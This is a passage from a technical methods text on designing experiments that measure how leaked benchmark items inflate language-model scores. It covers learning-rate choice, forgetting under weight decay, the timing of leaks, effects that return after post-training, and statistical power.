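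| Yang and colleagues | Choose the largest stable rate | 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, depending on the model | 16 rainfall records | About 6,200 steps |

For an experiment on accidental leakage, resuming the original learning rate schedule is usually best if the checkpoint makes that possible. With a finished model, the small learning rate from the end of its training is the safer default. If the budget covers a second pair of runs, warming the learning rate up again in that pair would show how much the conclusions depend on the rate.

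### Choosing a rate without looking at the leaked items

An experimenter who tries several learning rates and keeps the one that produces the most memorisation biases the result towards memorisation. Yang and colleagues avoided this with a selection rule that uses only background data, which are rainfall records unrelated to the planted ones.

One study compared forecasting models from four families (Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai and Lag-Llama), so it needed a rule for choosing each model's learning rate. The researchers trained each model on 3,000 background records for two epochs at rates of 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵, and measured the loss on 200 other background records. They then chose the largest rate that left this loss no more than 1% above its starting value. They fixed this rule before running any experiment with planted records.

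The two-epoch test turned out to be too short. The rule selected 3 × 10⁻⁵ for TimesFM, but in the full ten-epoch runs, the average training loss in some epochs jumped from about 1 to several hundred. Yang and colleagues then added a second condition, that no epoch's average training loss may exceed three times that of the first epoch. They applied it to every run, and only the TimesFM runs failed. They discarded those runs and repeated them at 10⁻⁵. The larger Moirai model didn't pass at any learning rate, so they left it out.

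The table gives the selected learning rates and the smallest number of exposures at which memorisation of exact copies was detectable. The lowest number tested in these runs was 10.

| Model | Selected rate | Exposures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46M and 709M | 10⁻⁴ | 20 |
| TimesFM, 200M and 500M | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| Lag-Llama | 10⁻⁴ | 80 |
| Moirai, small | 10⁻⁵ | None detected up to 320 |
| Moirai, large | None | – |

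Using the same learning rate for every model can mislead. At 10⁻⁴, which suits Chronos, Moirai's loss on unseen records got worse with every epoch, and Moirai showed no sign of memorising the planted records. A model whose training is breaking down may fail to memorise records however often it trains on them, so the lack of memorisation alone is not enough to show that Moirai resists contamination.

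The small Moirai model showed no memorisation at its selected learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Because that rate was ten times smaller than the one for Chronos, Yang and colleagues reran the model at 10⁻⁴, and it again showed none. They also checked whether Moirai's own loss function was hiding the effect by scoring a retrained copy with the loss used for TimesFM, and still found no memorisation. The result at 10⁻⁴ couldn't have been interpreted alone, but together the runs at the two rates suggest that the learning rate doesn't explain the lack of memorisation.

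The selected rates also make the models hard to compare. TimesFM needed half as many exposures as Chronos even though its learning rate was a tenth as high, which suggests that the same rate produces very different amounts of learning in different architectures. Yang and colleagues therefore describe each threshold as specific to a particular training schedule.

Their rule would need some changes for a study of benchmark leaks in language models. Taking the largest stable rate favours strong memorisation, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a typical leak. For realism, an experimenter could start from the rate at which the original run ended or paused, and use the background test only to reject that rate if training becomes unstable. The TimesFM failure is also a reason to run the test for as long as the planned experiment. The clean run can serve as this test if the experimenter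 completes it first and fixes the settings before scoring any leaked items.

### How long an update can survive weight decay

The learning rate also determines how quickly weight decay erases a leak, because AdamW multiplies the decay setting λ by the learning rate. With ĝ_t for the gradient after averaging and scaling, AdamW's update becomes

θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) · θ_{t−1} − η_t · ĝ_t

The next step multiplies all of θ_t, including the update just made, by (1 − η_{t+1} λ). The step after that multiplies it by (1 − η_{t+2} λ), and so on. After step T, what remains of an update made at step t is its original size times

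w(t, T) = (1 − η_{t+1} λ) · (1 − η_{t+2} λ) · … · (1 − η_T λ)

Bordt and colleagues call this product the cumulative weight decay. The final parameters equal the starting parameters times w(0, T), minus the sum of all the updates, each multiplied by its own w, so older updates are weighted less.

A simple bound follows. Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), the product is at most e^(−λ · η_avg · n), where n is the number of steps after the update and η_avg is the average learning rate over those steps. To make sure that no more than a fraction ε of the update remains, it is enough to train for

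n ≥ ln(1/ε) / (λ · η_avg)

steps. Take a decay setting of 0.1, a common choice, and let ε be 5%. The logarithm of 20 is about 3. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the bound is 3 / (0.1 × 0.0003), or about 100,000 steps. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ it is about 1 million. With 2.1 million tokens per step, those figures correspond to roughly 210 billion and 2.1 trillion tokens, far more than most continued pre-training experiments can afford.

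The table shows how much of an update weight decay leaves in place, again with λ = 0.1.

| Learning rate | After 5,000 steps | After 25,000 steps | After 100,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 86% | 47% | 5% | Almost nothing |
| 10⁻⁴ | 95% | 78% | 37% | Almost nothing |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 93% | 74% | 5% |

Batch size also matters because weight decay acts once per step. For the same amount of text, halving the batch size doubles the number of steps and squares the remaining fraction. Reporting the learning rate without the batch size and decay setting therefore omits much of what readers need to judge how fast a leak should fade. The product of λ and the sum of all later learning rates is a more useful single figure.

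### Measured forgetting and its relation to the bound

Bordt and colleagues tested whether models forget at this pace. They continued training the 124M model, which had just trained on some benchmark questions 144 times each, under four weight decay settings, keeping everything else the same. They tracked how quickly the loss gap between the leaked and held-out questions shrank and compared that rate with the cumulative weight decay.

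Stronger decay made the model forget faster. The time scales ranged from 120 steps for the strongest setting to 62,500 steps for a setting of 0.1. In all four runs, the model forgot faster than the cumulative weight decay alone would imply. Another run showed that models also forget without weight decay, so leaving it out, as in STAMP, slows forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

This is good causal evidence that weight decay contributes to forgetting, since nothing else changed. It is less useful for estimating how much weight decay contributes in ordinary training. The most relevant run used the common value of 0.1, but it used one small model. Another setting was 1, ten times the common value, and decay that strong may erase much of what a model knows along with the leaked questions.

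From this result, Bordt and colleagues hypothesise that models generally forget at least as fast as the cumulative weight decay. They then use published training settings to estimate how much early data large models have forgotten. By the end of training, updates from the first 40% have decayed to almost nothing for OLMo-7B, as have those from the first 10% for Llama 3 405B, assuming a decay setting of 0.1. In their own 124M model, a trace of the random starting parameters still remains. They call this analysis heuristic because they could not test it on models as large as OLMo-7B and Llama 3 405B.

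Even if the arithmetic is right, the bound covers only the direct contribution of one update, and that update also changes the gradients of every later step. A leak could therefore have a lasting effect after its own update has vanished. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they ran the experiment. Weight decay also shrinks useful updates as much as memorised answers. General abilities survive because later text keeps renewing them, and a memorised answer would also survive if the leaked question kept reappearing in the data.

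The bound is also a poor guide to how quickly a leak's effect on scores fades, because most of the forgetting may come from later gradients rather than from weight decay. A rough calculation illustrates this. Suppose that a run has 155,000 steps, as in the translation experiments, with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a cosine decay to 10% of the peak and a decay setting of 0.1. (Kocyigit and colleagues don't report the last three.) Multiplying the learning rate at the time of the leak by the fraction of the update that survives gives a crude measure of what should remain at the end:

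| Time of the leak | Learning rate, as a share of the peak | Fraction of the update left at the end | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of training | 81% | 29% | 23% |
| 60% of training | 41% | 68% | 28% |
| 90% of training | 12% | 95% | 12% |

Kocyigit and colleagues found that late leaks left more inflation at the end than early ones, although by this measure late leaks should have the smallest final effect. Without weight decay, the calculation would put them even further behind the early ones, at 12% against 81%. It leaves out changes in gradient size and in the model's capacity to memorise, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The rest is most likely because tens of thousands of later updates overwrite what the model learned from the leak, much faster than weight decay shrinks it.

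The same applies to continuations at a low learning rate. Kocyigit and Yildirim trained for about 5,700 steps after their last leak. If their learning rate was around 3 × 10⁻⁵ and their weight decay coefficient 0.1, decay would have removed less than 2% of the weight updates made by training on the leak. Yet the base models' scores were barely inflated by then, and the inflation came back when they fine-tuned the models on clean data. So a score that has returned to the clean model's level is weak evidence that the leak has left the parameters, especially after a short continuation at a low learning rate.

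## Placing the leak and deciding how much training follows it

A score taken right after a leak measures the leak's effect at its peak, because training has just made the leaked answers more probable and the model has not yet trained on enough other text to overwrite them. Developers rarely release a model at that moment, so the score is a poor guide to how much a leak inflates the scores of a finished model.

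To follow the decline, let n be the number of training steps since the leak ended. The score inflation at that point is

I(n) = S_cont(n) − S_clean(n)

where S_cont and S_clean are the scores of the contaminated and clean runs at the same step. I(0) is the peak. Experimenters have to choose both where in the run the leak occurs and how large n becomes before they stop. In a run of fixed length these choices are linked, because a later leak leaves less training after it.

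### Early, late and spread leaks

Kocyigit and colleagues compared timings most directly. They placed leaks 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through the training run, or spread them randomly between the 30% and 90% points.

Their main measure, BLEU, compares a translation with a human reference:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. Only a translation that matches the reference scores 100, and a good translation in different words can score far lower. BLEU is therefore very sensitive to memorised references. Kocyigit and colleagues also used MetricX, a learned measure of translation quality, and found the same general patterns.

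After the early leak of 100 copies, the 8B model's German-to-English score fell from its peak of about 70 to about 40. The clean model finished at 33.6, so around 6 points of inflation remained. The late leak produced a lower peak but a final score of 47.6, 14 points above the clean model's. Even a single late copy inflated the final score by 3.6 points.

This comparison can't show whether models retain late leaks better, because only 15,500 training steps followed the late leak, while 108,500 followed the early one. A fairer test would compare the two branches the same number of steps after their leaks, ideally with a constant learning rate so that it is the same for both.

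The spread leak produced no sharp peak but tended to leave the most inflation at the end. The spacing of the copies might explain this. Recency can't, because the last copies appeared no later than the late leak. A hundred copies spread over 93,000 steps come to about one every 930 steps, so the model keeps relearning each translation before it has lost all of the previous gain. Bordt and colleagues likewise found that evenly spaced copies inflate scores most. But Kocyigit and colleagues report that their timing results held in general even with one copy, which can't be spaced out. Something else must contribute in that case, perhaps the clipping of gradients when many test examples arrive together.

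Timing also affects the model's real improvement. On the following year's test set, which had not leaked, 100 copies in the middle of training raised the 8B model's final score by 1.4 to 1.6 points in four language pairs, while the same leak late in training raised it by 2.1 to 3.7 points. Having less time to forget doesn't fully explain the difference, because the late leak also gave a larger boost immediately after insertion. Kocyigit and colleagues suggest that a model that has trained longer generalises better from high-quality examples. An experimenter who uses a second benchmark to estimate real improvement should therefore score the model on it for every leak timing, instead of measuring the improvement once and subtracting the same amount from every result.

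In Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the extra texts during only one half or one quarter of each run. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter, the final model had not memorised the texts by any of the measures used. When all the insertions fell in the last quarter, the model memorised more than a model that had them spread through the whole run.

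That ordering is the reverse of the one for translation, probably because the designs differ. Hubble's last-quarter insertions were spread over 25 billion tokens and continued to the end of training, so they combined spacing with recency. The late translation leak was concentrated in one place and followed by 32.5 billion tokens of other text. Labels such as "late" and "spread" therefore mean little unless the experimenter also reports when the last copy appeared.

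### How quickly the inflation fades

Bordt and colleagues measured the decline in a model with 124 million parameters, for which one Chinchilla multiple is about 2.5 billion tokens. They trained it for one multiple on ordinary text, inserted the benchmark questions during the second, and then continued without them. They waited until the second multiple because other research suggests that models forget faster when they have not yet learned much about language.

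After one further multiple of training, the model still scored higher on the leaked questions than on the held-out ones at every dose, from 4 to 144 copies. After five multiples, no accuracy difference remained, even at 144 copies, and Bordt and colleagues call this contamination "completely forgotten".

The measurement can't rule out a small remaining effect. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's later replication, the 144-copy group had 2,000 questions and the held-out group had 10,000, so at an accuracy of 42%, the 90% margin of error on the difference between their accuracies is about two percentage points.

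The replication, in *Train Once, Answer All*, also suggests that "completely" is too strong. Bordt and Pawelczyk leaked a separate group of questions to their 1.5-billion-parameter model between the first and second Chinchilla multiples. Five multiples later, most of the effect had gone, but it was still statistically significant for the questions with 144 copies and those with four, though not for those with intermediate doses. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that differences between the groups of questions caused this odd pattern. If so, such differences could also explain some of the 144-copy result, and scoring the same groups on a clean model would help to check this.

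Forgetting also depends on what the model trains on after the leak. When Bordt and colleagues reused the same 100 million tokens, about 25 passes per Chinchilla multiple, the loss gap levelled off above zero. This is probably because a model that has already fitted the repeated text gets only small gradients from it, so less of what it learned from the leak is overwritten. Extending the training by reusing a small corpus will make leaks look more durable than they would be in a run on fresh text.

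Bordt and colleagues continued training OLMo and found that larger models forget too. Training on four copies of each benchmark question raised OLMo-7B's accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. The model lost 87% of that gain over the next 25,000 steps, which made up 13% of the training that remained in the original run. By then, its scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy were no longer significantly above their starting level.

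OLMo-1B gained 15 points from the same dose and lost 96% of that gain in 1% of its remaining training. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the models, because that 1% was about 3,500 steps, roughly a seventh as many as the larger model took. When Bordt and colleagues stretched the 1B curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two parameter counts, it closely matched the 7B curve. A model with six times as many parameters seems to need about six times as much text to forget the same leak.

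If that holds more generally, experimenters should plan the clean training in Chinchilla multiples. A model with N parameters that is to forget for m multiples needs

D_after = 20 · N · m

tokens after the leak. The table applies this to the experiments so far. The OLMo figures assume 4.2 million tokens per step, and the one for the translation model assumes that the clean model scored no higher at the time of the leak than at the end.

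| Model | Copies | Tokens after the leak | Chinchilla multiples | Share of the peak lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M (Bordt and colleagues) | 144 | 12.5 billion | 5 | All that the test could detect |
| OLMo-1B | 4 | About 15 billion | 0.6 | 96% |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | About 105 billion | 0.8 | 87% |
| 8B translation model, early leak | 100 | About 210 billion | 1.3 | At least 80%, roughly |

Most of the peak disappears within about one multiple in the larger models, but the last part can take much longer, especially at high doses. The scaling rule is based on only one leak in each of two related models, so it is good enough for choosing how long to continue training but not for correcting a score.

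### Inflation that returns after post-training

All these experiments scored models after pre-training alone, but most people use models that have also had post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested whether score inflation that has faded by the end of pre-training returns after post-training.

One study inserted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets, in the exact format of the evaluation prompt, at random positions in the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token continued pre-training run. It did this for all four of its models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Gemma 3.

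In the 1.5B Qwen model, the peak was much higher for MBPP than for GSM8K, and both scores then returned to about the clean level. Across the models, Kocyigit and Yildirim found no consistent, measurable inflation at the end of the 25 billion tokens.

The contaminated and clean models then received identical post-training on the benchmarks' training sets, which contained no test items. Each model went through two separate post-training procedures, with about the same number of update steps.

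The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked answers. For GSM8K, the model's input included each question, but gradients came only from the reasoning and the final answer.

The second was a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Here the model writes its own answers, 16 for each question, and a program gives each one a reward r. A correct mathematical answer earned two points, with smaller rewards for following the required format. For code, the main reward depended on the share of tests the program passed. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

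A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more probable and answers with a negative A_i less probable. It uses no worked solutions, so it can only reinforce answers the model already produces at least occasionally.

After either procedure, the contaminated models usually scored more than two points higher than the clean ones. The exception was the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K after fine-tuning, though the same model had the largest gap, about four points, after GRPO. In all the other models, the gap was wider after fine-tuning than after GRPO. The results for code cover only the larger models because the small ones' scores were noisy.

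The two procedures differed more clearly on benchmarks that had not leaked. Fine-tuning hardly changed the gap between contaminated and clean models on GSMPlus or HumanEval, so its extra gain was specific to the leaked benchmarks. GRPO gave the contaminated models a lead on GSMPlus and HumanEval as well as on the leaked benchmarks, though the lead was smaller on the two that had not leaked.

To study the effect of model size, Kocyigit and Yildirim subtracted the contaminated model's lead on GSMPlus from its lead on GSM8K. This difference grew with size in the base models and after fine-tuning, but shrank after GRPO and became negative in larger models. They conclude that larger models trained with GRPO turn leaked data into more general skill.

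That's plausible, but some of the lead on GSMPlus may come from memory of the GSM8K questions it is based on. HumanEval has less of this problem, but Kocyigit and Yildirim formatted it like MBPP, a format the contaminated models had trained on. The researchers themselves suspect that the exact evaluation prompt contributed to the wider gains. Another run that leaked the prompt format with unrelated problems would separate the effect of practice with the format from the effect of learning about the problems.

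### How strong the evidence for a return is

The gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. For each gap, Kocyigit and Yildirim computed a 95% interval whose half-width is

1.96 · √(SE_cont² + SE_clean²)

where each SE is the standard error that comes from the limited number of test questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at an accuracy near 50% the half-width is about 3.8 points. MBPP's usual test set has 500, which gives 6.2. A gap of two or three points is therefore hard to distinguish from zero in any single model.

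Showing that post-training reopened the gap is harder still, because that claim concerns a change:

R = I_after post-training − I_before post-training

R combines four scores, so if their errors were independent, its confidence interval on GSM8K would extend about 5.4 points either side of the estimate. The base models' gaps were near zero but measured only to within a few points, so some of the later lead may have existed before post-training.

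These intervals are too wide in one respect. Both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so comparing them question by question would usually be more precise. But the intervals also leave out variation between training seeds. Repeating the continuation, or only the post-training, with a different random seed could shift the scores by a point or more without any change in the leak.

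The best evidence is that all four contaminated models led on GSM8K after GRPO. If each were equally likely to come out ahead or behind, this would happen by chance one time in 16. The code results add some support, though they come from the same pairs of pre-training runs. Post-training probably does bring back some hidden inflation, but "two to four points" is a rough range for this set-up and shouldn't be used as a general estimate.

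Fine-tuning doesn't always widen the gap. In the MATH experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, it raised the test loss of heavily contaminated models, but it lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions on versions of the problems with changed numbers. So the models were getting better at such problems while forgetting the leaked solutions. They conclude that a drop in test accuracy after fine-tuning can be a good sign, because it may mean that the effect of the contamination is fading.

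The two studies started fine-tuning from very different points. Schaeffer and colleagues mixed the copies in throughout pre-training, so their models began fine-tuning with strong memorization that further training could easily weaken. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models were trained on a small leak followed by more than 23 billion tokens of other text, and their apparent inflation was already small when fine-tuning began. The models also differed in size, and one study measured loss while the other measured accuracy. Fine-tuning the same model after different amounts of post-leak training could show whether the starting point explains the difference in results.

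### Whether "forgotten" is the right word

"Forgotten" fits these results only if it describes the model's behavior. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) uses the word this way, to mean a change in a model's outputs on earlier data. By this definition, Kocyigit and Yildirim's base models had forgotten the leak when their scores returned to the clean level, even though something they had learned from it could still affect later training.

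*Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of private information that becomes accessible again after fine-tuning, separates behaviour from storage more explicitly. It calls information "hidden" when direct prompts recover little of it. The term implies neither that the information is gone nor that the model still stores it intact. Likewise, a gap that reopens after post-training doesn't show that five copies of GSM8K remain in the parameters, because the contaminated model may have kept only fragments, or a slight preference for the right answers that post-training strengthens.

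Psychologists look for such traces by measuring how quickly someone relearns what they seem to have forgotten. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies this "savings" test to speech models that trained on one language and then switched to another. The researchers retrained the models on the first language, checked performance every 100 steps, and recorded how many steps each needed to reach a set accuracy. The models with early exposure had an advantage.

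The same test would work for a leaked benchmark. The experimenter would copy the final contaminated and clean models, train both copies on the leaked items, and count the steps to a fixed loss or accuracy. With n_cont and n_clean for those counts, the saving is

(n_clean − n_cont) / n_clean

A saving of 0.25 means the contaminated model needed 25% fewer steps to relearn the items. Researchers should compare this with the saving on held-out items from the same benchmark, because a model that has practised the format may learn all such items faster. If the saving is larger for the leaked items, the model has kept some trace of them in particular. The test can't measure how much that trace would raise a score in normal use, so it complements the post-training comparison.

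### A schedule of measurements

These results call for at least three measurements, with the clean run scored at the same steps as the contaminated one.

| When to measure | What the gap shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the leak | Whether the model learned the items, and how high the peak is | It overstates the inflation in a finished model |
| After clean training | How much inflation survives in the base model | A gap near zero can hide a trace |
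| After identical clean post-training of both models | How much inflation would reach a model in its usual form | The result depends on the method, and seeds add noise |

The first measurement is needed to confirm that the leak had an effect. If there is no peak, a gap of zero at the end isn't evidence of forgetting, because the model may never have learned the items. When a leak lasts for several hundred steps, the model has already begun to forget the earliest items by the time the leak ends, so scoring a sample of items soon after their own batches gives a better estimate of the peak.

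Inflation falls fastest right after the leak, so it makes sense to measure often at the start of clean training and less often later. In a continuation like Kocyigit and Yildirim's, with about 5,500 steps after the leak, an experimenter could score both models 0, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 steps after it, and again at the end. At a constant learning rate, one pair of runs then provides the whole curve, and each checkpoint also shows the result of stopping there. With a decaying rate, a checkpoint is a less accurate substitute for a shorter run, because the shorter run would have lowered its rate sooner.

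The length of the clean training should depend on model size. The 23 billion tokens that followed Kocyigit and Yildirim's leak are 2.3 Chinchilla multiples for the 0.5B Qwen model but only 0.3 for the 4B Gemma model. If larger models need proportionally more text to forget, the 4B model received a much smaller share of what it needed. This may partly explain why the base models' GSM8K scores exceeded their GSMPlus scores by more at larger sizes. To compare sizes fairly, an experimenter could score each model after the same number of Chinchilla multiples as well as the same number of tokens.

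For the third measurement, both models need the same post-training data, settings and number of steps, and the experimenter should search that data for test items first. Post-training on a set as small as GSM8K's takes little compute compared with pre-training on 25 billion tokens, so the experimenter should use several seeds per model. This would show how much of a two-point gap is noise from post-training. Noise from pre-training can only be measured by repeating the continued pre-training runs.

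Post-training the checkpoints saved along the way, and not just the last one, would also be worthwhile. Suppose the base models' gap falls to zero as clean training continues. If the gap after post-training also falls, the clean training is gradually removing what the model kept from the leak. If the gap after post-training stays the same, the clean training is only hiding it, and a longer continuation would make the base model's score look cleaner without making the finished model's score more trustworthy.

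## Measuring score inflation, with a worked example

After deciding when to score the two runs, the experimenter has to choose what to measure. One measure can reveal a small leak that another misses. Even a clear difference between the runs may include real learning, which doesn't count as inflation.

### Loss, probabilities and answers

| Measure | How to compute it | Response to a small dose |
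|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer | Negative log-probability of the answer, given the question | Usually the first to change |
| Probability of the right option | Its probability divided by the total for all the options | Changes early |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Share of questions whose most probable option is right | Changes only when a different option comes out on top |
| Correctness of generated answers | Share of questions for which the model writes a correct answer | Often the last to change |

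To see why the loss can change while the score stays the same, take one multiple-choice question and define its margin as

m = log p(right option) − log p(best wrong option)

The model gets a question right if the margin m, the log-probability of the right option minus that of the best wrong option, is above zero. Suppose these log-probabilities are −12 and −10, and a leak raises the first to −10.5. The loss falls by 1.5, and the right option's probability, compared with the best wrong option alone, rises from 12% to 38%, but the answer is still wrong because m is −0.5. If a leak raises every margin by δ, the model gains only the questions whose margins were between −δ and 0. The loss also falls on questions the model already got right, which can't raise the score.

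The loss can even fall while the margin stays the same, because training on an item may make all its options more probable, including the wrong ones. Generated answers usually change last, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' MATH experiments. But this order doesn't always hold, since after reinforcement learning a model may solve more problems in its own words while the reference solutions become less probable.

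Loss also tends to be less noisy. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary scores with bits-per-byte, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. For models with about a billion parameters, each trained on a different corpus, they divided the spread of results across models by the fluctuation between the last checkpoints of a run. Switching to bits-per-byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, but only from 11.8 to 14.9 on HellaSwag. The spread comes from differences between corpora, so the improvement might not be the same when measuring the effect of a leak.

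Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, report even larger improvements, but they divide the average result by its standard deviation across training seeds, which overstates the advantage of probabilities over accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, this ratio is 46 for accuracy and 382 for the option probability, which averaged 0.268 with a standard deviation of 0.0007. A probability that stays near 0.27 in every run has a high ratio whether or not a leak can change it.

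In their MMLU tests, ten models with 7 billion parameters averaged 25.9%, close to chance, after training on 210 billion tokens when they had to choose a letter. When the same models were scored by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts, called a cloze format, they averaged 37.5% and varied less than half as much between seeds. The cloze format is therefore the better choice for a small model, provided that the leaked text has the same format.

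Score inflation is by definition part of the benchmark score, so the main outcome should be the metric the benchmark normally reports. The loss is most useful for checking that the model learned something from the leaked items. If the loss has changed but the score hasn't, the leak affected the model without measurably inflating its score.

### Subtracting real improvement

To remove real improvement from the gain, an experimenter can score both runs on an unleaked benchmark of the same skill as well, and calculate

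D = [S_cont(leaked) − S_clean(leaked)] − [S_cont(other) − S_clean(other)]

Kocyigit and Yildirim call this the contamination-gap difference. Each bracket already leaves out difficulty and drift. Subtracting the second bracket also removes real improvement and practice with the question format, as long as these raise both benchmarks by the same number of points. For Kocyigit and colleagues' English-to-German translations, D is 16.6 − 2.1, or 14.5 BLEU points.

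The condition fails if the second benchmark is much harder. Suppose the model memorises nothing from the leaked text, but the text gives it a real improvement that multiplies its odds of solving any problem by 1.5. On a benchmark where the clean model scores 50%, the score rises by 10 points. On one where the clean model scores 5%, it rises by 2.3 points. The double subtraction then gives nearly 8 points of inflation when there is none. A second benchmark that is nearly saturated causes the same error. If the leaked benchmark is the one near its floor or ceiling, the subtraction understates the inflation instead. The experimenter should therefore pick a second benchmark on which the clean model scores about the same, or do the subtraction in log-odds instead of percentage points.

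D is also wrong if the leak inflates the second score. If a share r of the inflation carries over, D recovers only 1 − r of it, and r can be large. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models from different families on the exact wording of 100 GSM8K questions, with four training seeds per model. Compared with questions that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. If the paraphrases had been the second benchmark, D would have been about 6 points, missing an estimated 76% of the leak's effect (95% interval 50% to 113%).

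In Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, by contrast, the gains didn't carry over to reworded problems, so the same subtraction would have removed nothing. The share that carries over evidently depends heavily on the model and the training method, and experimenters won't know it in advance. Reporting both brackets along with D is safer, because readers can then see whether a small D comes from a small gain on the leaked benchmark or from two large gains that cancel.

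Randomly held-out questions from the leaked benchmark can replace a second benchmark, as in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, if training on the leaked questions has little effect on scores for the held-out ones.

### Seeing the test items and practising the task

A model can also do better on MMLU because it has practised answering multiple-choice questions, even if it has never trained on an MMLU question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show how much this can matter in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, where they scored 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

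They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data for three epochs. The data for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and the data for GSM8K was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

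The effect of question format is further evidence that the newer models' lead came from practice. In the cloze format, newer and older models differed by about a point or less on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorizing the questions is unlikely to explain this gap, since it should have helped in the cloze format too.

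The same adjustment can be used in a leakage experiment. The experimenter trains the contaminated and clean models on the same task data, free of test items, and scores both. If the contaminated model's lead came only from practice, the clean model should catch up. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this prediction by giving copies of the older models one epoch of practice, which put them 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups received the full adjustment, the gap was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

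That test involved no leaked items, so it doesn't show what the adjustment does to memorised answers. Kocyigit and Yildirim's clean fine-tuning is essentially the same procedure, and it widened the gap for most of their models. In Schaeffer and colleagues' heavily contaminated models, fine-tuning instead weakened the memorised solutions. The gap after the adjustment therefore measures inflation in a model that has been trained on the task. That inflation may be larger or smaller than it was before the adjustment, so both figures are worth reporting.

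*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning at test time instead of task data. With this method, model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA agree about as well as they do after fine-tuning. The researchers checked it on held-out test sets because of concerns about overfitting to the test. This concern is more serious in a leakage experiment, since further training on the leaked questions could strengthen the memorised answers.

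Another option is to train the clean run on similar questions that aren't in the test. In a second fine-tuning experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained one group of models on unrelated instructions, another on arithmetic problems that shared no item with the test, and a third on the arithmetic problems plus half of the test questions. The score difference between the second and third groups is a fairer estimate of the leak's effect than the difference between the first and third. In continued pre-training, researchers can insert similar non-test questions into the clean run's data, in the same format and the same number of times as the test questions in the contaminated run.

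### A design worked through

Suppose an experimenter has 5,000 multiple-choice questions of 50 tokens each, with no near-duplicates. She randomly assigns 1,000 to each of five groups, with 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies of each question, respectively. The contaminated run makes one pass over 10 billion tokens that include these copies. The clean run starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same text in the same order, except that ordinary text replaces the copies.

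**Dose.** The leaked text comes to

1,000 · 50 · (0 + 1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 4.25 million tokens

or 0.04% of the run, a dilution of about 2,350 to 1. Three quarters of it belongs to the 64-copy group.

**Comparing two groups.** The simplest analysis compares a leaked group with the zero-copy group in the contaminated model. If accuracy is near 50% in both, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 2.2 percentage points

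She has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% power. The smallest effect she can reliably detect is therefore about 6.3 points.

An effect of 3 points would need

n = 2.8² · 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

questions per group, or 22,000 in all. MMLU, one of the larger benchmarks, has 14,042 test questions.

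**Pairing with the clean run.** Much of that standard error comes from chance differences in difficulty between the groups. The experimenter can avoid it by comparing each leaked question's result in the contaminated run with the result for the same question in the clean run. Only questions on which the runs disagree then contribute to the noise. If q is the share of such questions, the standard error is about

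SE = √(q/n)

With q at 15%, this is 1.2 points, and the smallest detectable effect falls to about 3.4 points. At that effect size, about 9.2% of the questions would go from wrong to right and 5.8% from right to wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it takes no extra questions. The size of the reduction depends on how similar the two models are. If they disagreed on 30% of the questions, the detectable effect would be 4.9 points. The 15% disagreement rate is an assumption, and she should replace it with a figure from a short pilot run.

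**Adding the zero-copy group back.** The paired comparison attributes the whole difference between the runs to the leak's direct effect. But the contaminated run includes 85,000 insertions of questions with answers, and it may have become better at the format. Subtracting the change in the zero-copy group removes such a general shift, and is the double subtraction within one benchmark. If the runs disagree on 15% of the zero-copy questions too, the standard error becomes

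SE = √(0.15/1,000 + 0.15/1,000) = 1.7 points

and the detectable effect rises to 4.9 points. Using 4,000 zero-copy questions instead of 1,000 would bring it down to 3.8 without adding a single leaked token.

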